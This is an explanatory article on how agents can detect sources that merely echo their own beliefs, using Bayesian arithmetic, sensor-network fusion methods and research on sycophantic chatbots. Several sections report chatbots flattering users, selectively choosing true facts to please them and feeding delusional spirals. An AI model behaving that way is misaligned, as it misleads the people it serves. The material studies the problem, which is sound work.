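# Detecting information sources that echo an agent's own beliefs

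## What an echoing source is and what its agreement is worth

People and machines that cannot check everything themselves rely on second opinions. They usually grow more confident when a second source agrees with them, and often they should. But agreement is informative only if the source could have revealed an error, which a source that just repeats their own view cannot do. Journalists and intelligence analysts know one form of this problem as circular reporting, in which a single statement arrives by several routes and is mistaken for several statements. The same thing can happen to AI systems that search the web, keep notes for later sessions and consult one another, and to the people who consult those systems.

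Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, whether a certain valve withstands 200 °C. On Monday the agent reads a badly scanned data sheet, estimates a 70% chance that it does, and writes on a public wiki that the valve probably withstands that temperature. On Thursday the company asks again in a new session, where the agent still has its estimate but no memory of the wiki entry. It finds the entry through a web search, assumes an engineer wrote it, and raises its estimate to 90%, although nobody has examined the valve in the meantime. AI agents may already be leaving posts that could cause such errors. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have traced likely posts by AI agents to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class, though much of this lacks independent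 confirmation.

An *agent* is any person, program or robot that holds beliefs, receives reports and acts on them. A *report* is any statement or reading that the agent receives from a source. The agent's *prior* is the probability it gives a claim before it receives the report, here 70%. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a belief on evidence, multiplies the prior odds by this ratio to give the new odds. A prior of 70% means odds of 7 to 3. If the entry had come from an engineer who is right four times in five, the ratio would be 0.8/0.2 = 4, the new odds 28 to 3, and the new belief about 90%. The agent did this arithmetic correctly on Thursday, but the source it assumed did not exist.

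*Corroboration* is support from a second report that does not descend from the same *root source*, the first observation or statement in a chain of reports. The wiki entry descends from the agent's own reading of the data sheet, so it corroborates nothing. It would still pass a *self-consistency check*, which compares reports only with the agent's own model, memory or other answers. One common check of this type is self-consistency decoding. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes it as sampling several lines of reasoning from a language model and picking the most frequent answer.

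### When a report is an echo

An echo is a report that would have been different if the agent had believed something different. A report can be written as R = f(W, B, U), where W is the state of the world, B is what the agent believes, and U is everything else that affects the source, including noise. R is an echo if changing B alone would change it, and a pure echo if it depends only on B.

The comparison has to hold the facts fixed, because beliefs normally depend on them. If the valve failed at 150 °C, the data sheet would probably have led the agent to a different belief, and an honest engineer would also have written something different, but that does not make the engineer an echo. An echo can be correct, if the belief it repeats is correct, but it gives the agent no reason to hold that belief more firmly.

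Two honest observers can agree often enough to look like an echo because both are usually right. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions. At 95% accuracy, they agree on about 90%. If one observer's belief were changed without changing the facts, an echoing source would change its report to match, while an honest observer would not.

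Reports copied from a third source are harder to tell apart from echoes, because counting them in full is a mistake. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, give an example in which two friends, Alex and Jessie, both predict a storm. Each has heard a weather forecast that is right 80% of the time and passes it on imperfectly (the figures fit friends who relay forecasts correctly 80% of the time). Alex's report raises the listener's belief from 50% to 68%. Jessie's raises it further, to 82% if she heard a separate forecast and to 76% if both heard the same one. Her report has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Even when the forecast is shared, her report adds some evidence because it makes the listener surer of what the forecast was. Neither friend's report is an echo, because neither depends on what the listener believed beforehand.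 Coady, in *When experts disagree*, makes a related objection to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, arguing that it is not true in general that non-independent opinions add nothing.

An agent may also choose a source because it shares the agent's views. A reader who buys her own party's newspaper would have read a different report if she held different views, but only because she would have bought a different newspaper. The newspaper she did buy would have printed the same article for any reader, so the definition must also hold the source fixed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) draws the same distinction between search engines and chatbots. Someone who searches for "caffeine health risks" filters text that already exists, while a language model generates text on demand and can fit it to the person asking. The newspaper reader can get a different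 view by buying another newspaper, but a user who changes the topic or wording may still get an echo from a chatbot that adapts to each user.

### Four kinds of echo

The valve case belongs to the first kind, in which the agent's own output returns. The route can be a web page, a stored memory or another agent. Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024), in *Belief sharing*, simulated two agents looking for an object on a network of locations. Both started with a slight belief that it was at location 11 or 13, and the experimenters kept them from gathering any further evidence about where it was. The agents then told each other their beliefs, over and over, and grew steadily more confident. Each message combined the sender's prior with the sender's latest observation, so a prior that both agents held went into the sum twice. When the agents sent only what the observation had contributed, the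 growth stopped. (Across all starting positions, the two ways of sharing found the object about equally often, so the fault does its damage in particular situations.)

This can happen without a second party. *One Argument Against An Army*, from Read the Sequences, describes a citizen of Freedonia who has three arguments that neighbouring Sylvania is behind a series of meteor strikes. Each time he hears a new counterargument, he repeats the same three, decides that three outweigh one, and becomes more certain. Each counterargument should have lowered his confidence a little, because he had already counted the three arguments.

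The second kind is the source that aims to please, such as a courtier, a nervous subordinate or a language model prone to *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the view its user has expressed. Training on human ratings contributes to sycophancy because raters often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. The model may well have reached the better answer first. Mytsyk and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning often led to one conclusion but its final line gave the opposite. A source can also please without saying anything false, by picking from the true facts it knows the one that suits the listener. Its report is still an echo, because a listener with the opposite view would have been told a different fact.

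A source that shares the agent's training or data does not meet the strict definition. If two copies of one language model learned the same mistake from the same textbook, talking one copy out of it would not stop the other from repeating it. The second copy's report therefore does not depend on the first copy's belief, and both depend on the textbook. This is the same structure as with Alex and Jessie, with the agent in Jessie's place. Pilditch and colleagues point out that shared evidence, conferring and a shared background can produce the same correlations but behave differently when circumstances change. That is a good reason to treat this case separately, even though it belongs on the list.

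The last kind of source tailors its reports to deceive. A swindler who has read a firm's correspondence forges the confirmation the firm expects, and would have forged a different one if the firm had expected something else. Like the first two kinds, this kind strictly meets the definition.

In all four cases, agreement is as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. The wiki entry, the flattering answer, the second copy's mistake and the forged letter would all have turned up even if the agent had been wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the agent should hardly change its odds. An agent that treats the source as independent applies a ratio of about 4 and becomes overconfident. If the deceiver confirms only false claims, his agreement is evidence against them.

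### What agreement is worth when a source sometimes echoes

Few sources echo all the time. The simplest model of a source that sometimes echoes has two parameters, the *echo rate* e and the accuracy a. With probability e, the source repeats whatever the agent believes. Otherwise it checks the claim itself and reports correctly with probability a. Whether it echoes must not depend on whether the claim is true. Mytsyk and colleagues assume the same mixture for a sycophantic language model, except that when their model isn't echoing, it reports its own belief, which may be wrong. Here, the accuracy a replaces that belief.

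If the claim is true and the agent believes it, the source agrees whenever it echoes and also whenever it looks and gets it right, which makes e + (1 − e)a. If the claim is false, the source agrees whenever it echoes and whenever it looks and gets it wrong, which makes e + (1 − e)(1 − a). The likelihood ratio of an agreement is therefore

(e + (1 − e)a) / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

With a = 0.8 and an agent that starts at 70%, the numbers come out as follows.

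| Echo rate e | Ratio when the source agrees | Belief after agreement | Belief after disagreement | Share of reports that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 90% | 37% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| 0.9 | about 1.07 | 71% | 37% | 4% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% | (never happens) | 0% |

The worth of agreement falls quickly at first as e rises. A source that echoes half the time has lost much more than half its worth, because e appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction and soon far exceeds the small probability of an honest mistake. Greater accuracy does not help much. Even with a = 1 the ratio is only 1/e, so agreement from a source that echoes half the time can at most double the odds.

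Unlike agreement, disagreement deserves the same weight from a flatterer as from an honest adviser. A source never disagrees while it is echoing, so every disagreement comes from a time when it actually looked. The probability of a disagreement is (1 − e)(1 − a) if the claim is true and (1 − e)a if it is false. The factor 1 − e cancels, so the ratio is 4 against the claim at any echo rate below 1. However, the agent will seldom hear a flatterer disagree. At e = 0.9, only about one report in 26 is a disagreement.

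That result assumes the source doesn't choose when to disagree. Suppose it echoes the agent 50% of the time, deliberately contradicts the agent 30% of the time regardless of the truth, and reports its own observation the remaining 20%. Disagreement then has probability 0.34 if the claim is true and 0.46 if it is false, so the ratio against the claim drops from 4 to about 1.35. A deceiver who knows the truth can mislead the agent further by objecting only when the agent is right, which makes each objection evidence for the agent's belief. Such a source may also stage harmless disagreements to earn trust. The fourth column of the table is therefore unreliable for a source that chooses its disagreements.

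*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) takes 50% to 70% as an order-of-magnitude figure for e in chatbots, based on a 2025 benchmark called SycEval. With a = 0.8, an agreement would be worth 1.5 at the low end of that range and 1.2 at the high end. The figure comes from models that are no longer current and from tests in which users pushed back on answers, so it is no guide to any particular system today. On a set of true-or-false questions, Mytsyk and colleagues found that a small model changed its answer in 23% of cases when the user first voiced an opinion. That rate undercounts echoes, because an echoing model doesn't change an answer that already matches the user's opinion.

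Misjudging a single report does limited harm, but the error compounds. If an agent gives each agreement a ratio of 4, ten agreements multiply its odds by about a million. At e = 0.9, if the source has a fresh chance to look at the world before each report, the correct factor for all ten is about 1.9. An agent that started at even odds should then be 65% confident, but it becomes almost certain.

Batista and Griffiths prove a similar result for a source that supplies examples instead of verdicts. The agent names a hypothesis h*, drawn from its current beliefs p(h), and the source returns an example drawn from p(d | h*) instead of from the world. Averaged over the hypotheses the agent might have named, the examples follow exactly the distribution the agent already expected, so its average belief after updating is still p(h). But in a single conversation, the agent keeps getting examples from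 the same h* and becomes more and more convinced of it.

An experiment tested this on 557 people, who had to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three are even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence out of 100, and a chatbot gave them three new numbers between rounds. When the chatbot gave random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. When it was an unmodified GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule and average confidence rose by 5.4 points. The examples fitted the true rule in both groups, so the damage came only from how the examples were selected. The gap is wide, but the comparison between these two groups was exploratory, and 16% of the random-number group gave no final confidence rating.

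Chandra and colleagues simulated longer conversations, of 100 rounds, with a user who starts undecided and reasons perfectly except that she assumes the chatbot is impartial. When the chatbot always echoed, half of the simulated users reached 99% confidence in the false answer at some point, depending on which opinion they voiced first. An echo rate of 10% was enough to raise that share above what an impartial chatbot produced, even when the chatbot could mention only true facts.

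Knowing that a source may echo its beliefs only partly protects an agent. For a single report, an agent unsure of e can put its average estimate into the formula and get the right answer. Over several reports, it has to estimate both e and the truth from the same evidence. Simulated users who did this reached false certainty much less often than those who did not, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when the true echo rate was between 10% and 50%. At 60% and above, the risk fell because the flattery was easy to spot. A chatbot limited to true facts misled these wary users more than one that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective use of true facts is harder to detect statistically.

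## How agreement misleads an agent about whom to trust

An agent seldom knows in advance how accurate a source is or how often it echoes the agent's own beliefs. It has to estimate both from the source's reports, and often it can only compare those reports with what it already believes. A source that agrees with the agent then looks accurate, so the agent gives more weight to its later reports. An echo of one belief can therefore lead the agent to trust the source too much on other claims.

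### Why agreement is often a good sign

Someone who thinks Rome is roughly 1,000 km from Paris will rightly trust a website that gives 1,100 km over one that gives 9,000 km. If an agent's own belief is well founded, it is close to the truth, and so are the answers of accurate sources. Accurate sources will therefore give answers close to the agent's belief, while bad sources could give any answer.

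Martinez and Tenev (2020), in *Optimal Echo Chambers*, consider an agent who has an estimate of some quantity, such as next year's economic growth, and knows roughly how uncertain that estimate is. The agent can't tell good sources from bad ones, whose reports have a larger variance (average squared distance from the truth). The paper proves that the probability that a report within any fixed distance of the agent's estimate comes from a good source approaches 1 as the variance of the bad sources grows without limit. This happens because the bad sources' reports spread out so thinly that hardly any fall within that distance. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro had earlier shown something similar for questions with only two possible answers.

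The effect appears even with moderate numbers. In Martinez and Tenev's example, half the sources are good, the agent's uncertainty has a variance of 1, and the errors of good and bad sources have variances of 0.5 and 3. Around the agent's estimate, reports from good sources therefore have a variance of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and reports from bad sources have a variance of 1 + 3 = 4. If the distributions are normal, a report that matches the estimate exactly has a 62% chance of coming from a good source. The chance drops to 42% for a report two standard deviations away and 20% for one three away. If the agent can hear only one report, it does best to restrict itself to reports within about 2.35 standard deviations of its estimate, which reduces the number of inaccurate reports it hears but also excludes some that are surprising and accurate.

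All this assumes that the sources' errors are unrelated to the agent's own. Martinez and Tenev remark in a footnote that a reader would want to disregard a news report if she realised it cited the same primary source she had used to form her view. An echo violates the assumption completely because it repeats the agent's error. Its report matches the agent's estimate exactly, so the agent gives it the most credit. The theorem also assumes that the bad sources' reports are scattered. As Martinez and Tenev note, favouring reports close to one's own estimate does not screen out sources whose reports vary little but are unrelated to the truth.

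### Ten agreements and three explanations

Suppose an agent is 70% sure of each of ten unrelated yes-or-no claims, and rightly so, in that it gets about seven in ten such claims right. A new source agrees with it on all ten. The agent considers three explanations:

- The source is reliable, and right 80% of the time (prior 0.6).
- The source is noise, no better than a coin toss (prior 0.3).
- The source is an echo and repeats whatever the agent believes (prior 0.1).

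A reliable source agrees with the agent when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. Noise agrees half the time, and an echo always agrees. Ten agreements in a row therefore have probability 0.62¹⁰ ≈ 0.0084 from a reliable source, 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.0010 from noise, and 1 from an echo. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.0050, 0.0003 and 0.1. Dividing the last of these by their sum gives a probability of about 95% that the source is an echo.

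An agent that never considered that the source might be echoing it does the same calculation with only the other two explanations, starting from probabilities of two-thirds and one-third. It ends up 94.5% sure that the source is reliable.

| Agreements in a row | Echo | Reliable | Reliable, for an agent that ignores echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1% | 59.8% | 71.3% |
| 3 | 35.7% | 51.0% | 79.2% |
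| 5 | 60.8% | 33.4% | 85.4% |
| 10 | 94.9% | 4.8% | 94.5% |

The mistake matters most on the next claim. If the source agrees on an eleventh claim, of which the agent is also 70% sure, an agent that ignores the possibility of echoing becomes 89% sure, while one that considers it becomes only 71% sure.

Agreement on all ten claims is suspicious because this agent is wrong about three claims in ten, and an honest source should disagree with it on some of those. Even a source that is never wrong would agree with it on all ten only 2.8% of the time. The suspicion depends little on the prior. An agent that starts with a 1% probability of an echo, and keeps the other two explanations in the same proportion, still ends up with a 63% probability of an echo. The suspicion depends more on how often the agent is right. If the agent were 95% sure of each claim and right that often, honest sources would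 agree with it far more often, and the probability of an echo would reach only 69%.

A single disagreement rules out a source that always echoes the agent, but not one that occasionally strays from the agent's view. If an echoing source strays 5% of the time, there is still a 48% probability that the source is an echo after nine agreements and one disagreement.

### When the agent's own judgement is the yardstick

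*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) examines an agent that, unlike the one in this example, is slightly wrong about how good its own judgement is. Each period the agent faces a new question, such as how well masks stop a disease or how much fraud there was in an election. It forms a view from its own reasoning and experience, reads a source, and never learns the true answer. Over many periods it learns how strongly the source's reports correlate with its own views, and infers from this how accurate the source is.

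Let a be the correlation between the agent's reasoning and the truth, and b the correlation between its reasoning and a partisan slant. Let α and β be the same two correlations for the source. The agent then observes a correlation of aα + bβ between the source and itself. Because it believes its own reasoning is free of slant, it takes b to be zero and divides by a. Its estimate of the source's accuracy is

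α + bβ/a.

The second term is the error, and a small slant can make it large if the agent's reasoning is weak. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.4 gets a correct estimate of 0.4, but a purely partisan source on the agent's side, with an accuracy of zero, gets 0.5. The agent therefore prefers the partisan source. This happens because an agent with weak reasoning expects to agree only slightly even with a perfect source, so even slight agreement leads it to a high estimate of accuracy.

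Reading widely may not help agents judge whom to trust. In the version of the model where agents see all sources in every period, the extra variety can improve their judgment, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Agents also cannot solve the problem by no longer relying on their own reasoning. Gentzkow and colleagues show that an agent that takes nothing on faith could never work out whether a given source is perfectly right, worthless or perfectly wrong.

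Sources in this model may share the agent's slant, but they do not copy its reasoning. If a source did, the agent would observe a correlation of 1. By the same logic, an agent that assumes its own reasoning is free of slant and the source works independently could explain this only by supposing that both are always right. An echo would therefore make the agent trust both the source and itself more. Gentzkow and colleagues find a milder form of this overconfidence even without copying, when agents are unsure how accurate their own reasoning is.

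### Filtered evidence

A source that picks true facts to suit the listener can also earn undeserved trust. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the outset. A friend flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. The listener must then judge how likely it is that the coin favours heads.

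The right conclusion depends on why the friend mentioned those flips. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* works out two cases. If he had decided beforehand to report flips 4, 6 and 9 however they landed, each head doubles the odds, which become 8 to 1, or 89%. If he reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds become 1 to 16, or 6%.

Now suppose he knows that the listener thinks the coin favours heads, and he wants to please her. He reports three heads whenever at least three flips landed heads. He can do this 99.7% of the time if the coin favours heads and 70% of the time if it favours tails, so his report has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. It should leave the listener 59% confident that the coin favours heads. If she believes he chose which flips to report before seeing how they landed, the same report will leave her 89% confident,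 even though it is true.

More data makes the problem worse if the source controls what the listener sees. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time will still produce about 100 tails in 10,000 flips, enough for a source that reports only the tails to argue that the coin favours them. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* suggests that a source that must be selective should at least disclose how it chooses what to report, because a listener who knows this can correct for it.

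*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against the opposite mistake, dismissing every unwelcome argument because somebody selected it. Someone who already knows her own side's best arguments has no reason to think that more favourable facts are being kept from her, so she should count the unwelcome fact as evidence.

### Simulated conversations with a flattering chatbot

Chandra and colleagues built a model in which a simulated user has to learn about both the world and her source from the same filtered replies. These users often became certain of false answers.

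1. The user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. She picks it at random in proportion to her belief, so a user who is 60% sure of "yes" states it six times in ten.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the question. Each points to the true answer with probability 3/5 and to the false one with probability 2/5.
3. With probability e, the echo rate, the chatbot gives whichever reply will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated. Otherwise it reports one of its two facts at random.
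4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The chatbot has no preferred answer and supports whatever the user has just stated. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 of these 100-round conversations for each echo rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and counted how many users ever became at least 99% confident of the false answer. They tested two chatbots, one that could invent facts and one that could only choose between its two true ones. They also compared a naive user, who thinks the chatbot is impartial, with an informed user, who knows it may echo.

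A naive user multiplies her odds on an answer by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for every reply that supports it. If she starts at even odds, twelve more replies for the false answer than against it make her over 99% confident in it. An impartial chatbot produces such a surplus by chance in fewer than 1% of conversations.

The model's settings show why echoing changes this so much. Suppose a naive user already states the false answer nearly every time. An impartial chatbot contradicts her in 60% of its replies, so on average she drifts back towards the truth. A chatbot that can invent facts supports her whenever it echoes and in 40% of its other replies. Once the echo rate e passes one-sixth, more than half of its replies support her, and she drifts further into the error. A truthful chatbot can support her by echoing only when at least one of its two facts favours the false answer, which happens 64% of the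 time (1 − 0.6²), so it needs an echo rate above about 42% to have the same effect. Below these thresholds, the pull towards the truth is still weaker than with an impartial chatbot, so more users reach false certainty by bad luck.

Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, to separate the effect of flattery from that of inaccuracy. This chatbot also led some naive users to false certainty, but at every rate of invention above zero it did so less often than the chatbot that fitted its inventions to the user. Adapting to the user's belief therefore adds to the harm done by false information.

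The informed user knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it echoes. She starts by treating every echo rate as equally likely, and estimates the rate along with the answer. A general property of Bayesian updating limits her risk. If she starts at even odds and her model of the source is correct, she can reach 99% confidence in a false answer in at most one in 99 conversations, averaged over the echo rates she thought possible.

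The agent can easily spot heavy flattery. At e = 0.9, a chatbot that invents facts supports her 96% of the time when she is right and 94% when she is wrong, so she soon stops updating much and stays undecided.

A moderate rate of agreement is ambiguous evidence. Suppose 70% of the replies have supported her opinion. A chatbot that echoes half the time would produce that figure if she were wrong (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), and one that echoes a quarter of the time would produce it if she were right (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6). She can tell these apart only by looking at the replies she got when she stated the opposite opinion, and she states that opinion less often as she becomes surer of her own. She also has good reason to keep listening, since a fair share of the replies are informative, but an unlucky run of those can lead her to the wrong conclusion.

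The arithmetic also supports Chandra and colleagues' suspicion that selected truths are harder to detect than inventions. As e rises from 0 to 1, the rate at which a chatbot that invents facts supports a false opinion rises from 40% to 100%. For a truthful chatbot, it rises only from 40% to 64%, so even constant flattery looks moderate. The truthful chatbot may also have misled informed users more because they never had reason to stop listening to it, which left them exposed to bad luck. At every echo rate, it supports true opinions 20 percentage points more often than false ones.

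The model is a simplification, with one question that has two answers, facts of equal strength, and a user who consults nobody else, never leaves and states an opinion every round. A conversation counts as a failure even if the user later recovers. Chandra and colleagues chose the settings arbitrarily, though they report that the patterns don't depend strongly on them. They regard ideal reasoning as an upper limit on how well people could resist. That holds for reasoning inside the conversation, but a real user can also ask someone else.

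Real cases show that suspicion alone may not be enough to stop a spiral. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, and sometimes dismissed counter-evidence. The logs show that flattery was common in these conversations, but not that it caused the users' beliefs.

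### How people judge their sources

People are quite good at learning whom to trust if somebody tells them the right answers. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge which of two policies, blue or green, was better on an imaginary planet. In each round, five experts from a "news station" each endorsed one of the two. Participants spent 28 rounds with each of four stations. The experts at one station were right 75% of the time, those at another endorsed at random, and those at a third were wrong 75% of the time. The fourth station's experts were slanted toward blue, endorsing it 90% of the time when blue was better and half the time when green was better.

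In the first experiment, 123 people saw the correct answer after every round. They learned to follow the helpful station, largely ignore the random one and believe the opposite of the misleading one. They had more trouble with the station slanted toward blue. When only three of its five experts endorse blue, Bayes' rule gives an 81% probability that green is the better policy, because a station with that slant would normally have more experts endorsing blue. Participants were close to undecided on average, and most never properly learned the slant.

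In the second experiment, 111 people never saw the correct answer. They saw only the votes of a second panel, and knew that its experts were right 75% of the time. They still gave some weight to the random station, and did worse than chance in the first half of their rounds with the misleading one. On average, they made no detectable correction for the slant. In both experiments, people initially expected the stations to be helpful. Neither experiment tested echoes, because none of the stations adapted to the participants' beliefs. But a person who can check a source only against her own opinion has even less evidence to judge it by than the second group had.

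Experiments with real chatbots have had more mixed results than the simulations. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30 that included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

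The ordinary chatbot favoured people's leanings, offering 63% more arguments for them than against. But it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with those who decided alone. It also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic version weakened the moderating effect, but did not push people measurably further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to drive people apart.

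This is good evidence that a flattering source can still be useful on balance. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the result to the chatbot supplying enough real information to outweigh the flattery, which fits a source that echoes only part of the time. The number-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths had a different result, perhaps because the chatbot there contributed little except examples that fitted the user's guess. That result also has a weakness, because their planned comparison between a chatbot that deliberately confirmed people's guesses and one that deliberately contradicted them found no statistically significant difference. With the first, 8.4% of people found the rule, compared with 14.1% with the second.

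Conlon and Schwardmann's result also doesn't rule out the spirals in the simulations. They measured average shifts after a chat about a single decision, while Chandra and colleagues counted rare failures over 100 rounds. A chatbot could improve most people's decisions and still lead a few into serious delusions. Testing for that would take far more people and much longer conversations about questions on which they already have views.

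It's less clear whether people trust flatterers more. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2025) in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports two user studies in which people felt less respected by an objective chatbot than by an ordinary or a sycophantic one. Participants became slightly more confident in their opinions after three or four exchanges, with no significant difference between the chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, however, found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These findings are compatible if people like about as much agreement as ordinary chatbots already give. In that case, users' ratings can be used to detect a chatbot that flatters crudely, but not one that flatters as much as people have come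 to expect.

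## Tracing a report back to its origin

An agent that judges a source by how often the source agrees with it is using its own beliefs as the standard. It can instead check a report's *provenance*, the record of where the report came from and what its author derived it from. If the report traces back to something the agent said earlier, it is an echo. Provenance is a sensible first check because the agent can establish this without judging whether the content is true. Engineers worked out much of the mathematics for networks of sensors, where an estimate can easily come back to the machine that sent it.

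### Double counting in sensor networks

Suppose a robot estimates its distance from a beacon with an error variance of 4 square metres, a typical error of 2 metres. It sends the estimate to a second robot, which has no sensor and sends the same estimate back. The first robot treats this as an independent measurement and combines the two by the standard method of adding their *precisions* (1 divided by the variance). Since 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, the variance falls to 2. Each time the robot sends out its new estimate and gets it back, the variance halves again, reaching 0.125 after the fifth return. The robot now calculates its typical error as about 35 centimetres, although neither robot has taken a new measurement.

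The size of the error depends on which estimate returns to the robot. If its original estimate returned five times, instead of its latest one, the robot would add six precisions of 1/4 and get a variance of about 0.67. That is far too small, but the error grows much faster when the latest, already overconfident estimate returns each time.

Engineers call it *data incest* when an agent counts one piece of information several times because it returns by different routes. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (Krishnamurthy and Hoiles, 2015) gives the example of a diner who rates a restaurant as excellent on a review site. A second diner goes there because of the rating and also leaves a good one. The first diner sees the second rating, takes it as confirmation, and posts another good rating.

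Two people are enough for an opinion to return to its source and be counted again as new evidence. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles analysed an experiment in which 36 students, working in pairs over 1,658 trials, took turns judging which of two grids had the larger circles. Each could see the partner's previous answer. In 79% of trials, one student's answer could have influenced the partner's and then come back as apparent confirmation. In 21% of trials, this pattern occurred and a student also changed their answer. The experiment can't show that double counting caused the changes, because nobody recorded what the students privately saw.

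### Dividing out what two beliefs share

If two agents know what information they have in common, they can combine their beliefs correctly. Ahmed (2019), in *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations*, gives the general rule:

combined belief ∝ p_A(x) · p_B(x) / p_C(x).

Here p_A and p_B are the two agents' probability distributions for the unknown quantity x, and p_C is the distribution based only on the information they share. Multiplying p_A by p_B counts the shared information twice, and dividing by p_C removes one copy. The rule assumes that what each agent learned separately is independent of what the other learned separately, once x is known.

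For normal distributions, the precisions follow the same pattern, 1/v = 1/v_A + 1/v_B − 1/v_C. The second robot knew only what the first had told it, so all three variances are 4 and the result is 4. If the second robot had also made its own measurement, with a variance of 4, it would have sent back an estimate with a variance of 2. The formula would then give 1/4 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/2, or a variance of 2, which is correct for two measurements. Without the subtraction, the robot would get a variance of 1.33.

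The common part includes any starting assumption both agents hold. This is why the two agents Çatal and colleagues simulated grew more confident just by exchanging beliefs.

The difficulty is knowing p_C. A *channel filter* solves this by keeping a running record, for each link, of the information the two agents already share. It works well in a tree-shaped network, because only one route connects any two agents and everything they share has passed along it. If the network has loops, information can also arrive by another route, which the link's record misses. Each agent then has to track the *pedigree* of every item it has ever sent or received, which Ahmed describes as cumbersome and computationally demanding.

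### When the overlap is unknown

*Covariance intersection* is a way to combine two estimates safely without knowing what they share. The agent picks a weight ω between 0 and 1 and computes

1/v = ω/v_A + (1 − ω)/v_B,

x = v · (ω · x_A/v_A + (1 − ω) · x_B/v_B),

where x_A and x_B are the two estimates. (If x has several components, covariance matrices replace the variances and matrix inverses replace the divisions.) Ahmed treats this as a special case of a broader rule that multiplies p_A raised to the power ω by p_B raised to the power 1 − ω. The common part appears in both factors, and since the two exponents add up to 1, it counts exactly once whatever the weight.

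When the robot's own estimate returns to it, the formula gives ω/4 + (1 − ω)/4 = 1/4, so the variance stays at 4 however many times this happens.

Covariance intersection also discards real confirmation. If the second robot had made a separate measurement with a variance of 4, the correct combined variance would be 2, but covariance intersection would still give 4. For a single quantity, the new precision is a weighted average of the old ones, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. The broader rule has the same effect on a yes-or-no claim. Two people who are each 70% sure stay at 70%, even if they reached that view separately.

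Agents can still gain from combining their estimates if they know different things. Suppose one robot locates an object with a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and another has a variance of 9 from east to west and 1 from north to south. Combining their estimates with equal weights gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions, compared with 0.9 if the robots knew that their estimates were independent.

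One common rule picks the weight that leaves the result equally far from both inputs. Ahmed warns that if one robot switches off its sensors while the other collects a great deal of new data, this rule can discard much of that data. Covariance intersection also assumes the stated variances are correct, so if a robot has already become overconfident and lowered its variance to 0.125, the method won't raise it.

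### When double counting can be undone exactly

Krishnamurthy and Hoiles worked out when an agent can exactly remove double counting using only the beliefs that others report to it directly. They draw a graph in which each node is an agent at a particular time, so a diner in January and the same diner in March are two nodes. An arrow runs from each node to every node that receives its report.

The correct belief at node n counts every earlier contribution that reached it once, by however many routes it came. In logarithms, this belief is a weighted sum of the beliefs at earlier nodes. The weights are

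w_n = T⁻¹ t_n,

where T is a table of ones and zeros showing which earlier nodes can reach which others (each node counts as reaching itself), and t_n shows which of them can reach node n. The weights depend only on the graph, so someone who knows who spoke to whom can compute them without seeing any of the reports. Exact removal is possible if and only if every earlier node with a non-zero weight reports directly to node n.

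Their example has seven nodes. Node 1 reports to nodes 3, 4 and 7, and node 2 reports to node 4. Node 3 reports to node 5, node 4 to node 6, and nodes 5 and 6 both report to node 7. Node 1's information therefore reaches node 7 three times: directly, through nodes 3 and 5, and through nodes 4 and 6. The weights at node 7 are +1 for node 5, +1 for node 6 and −1 for node 1.

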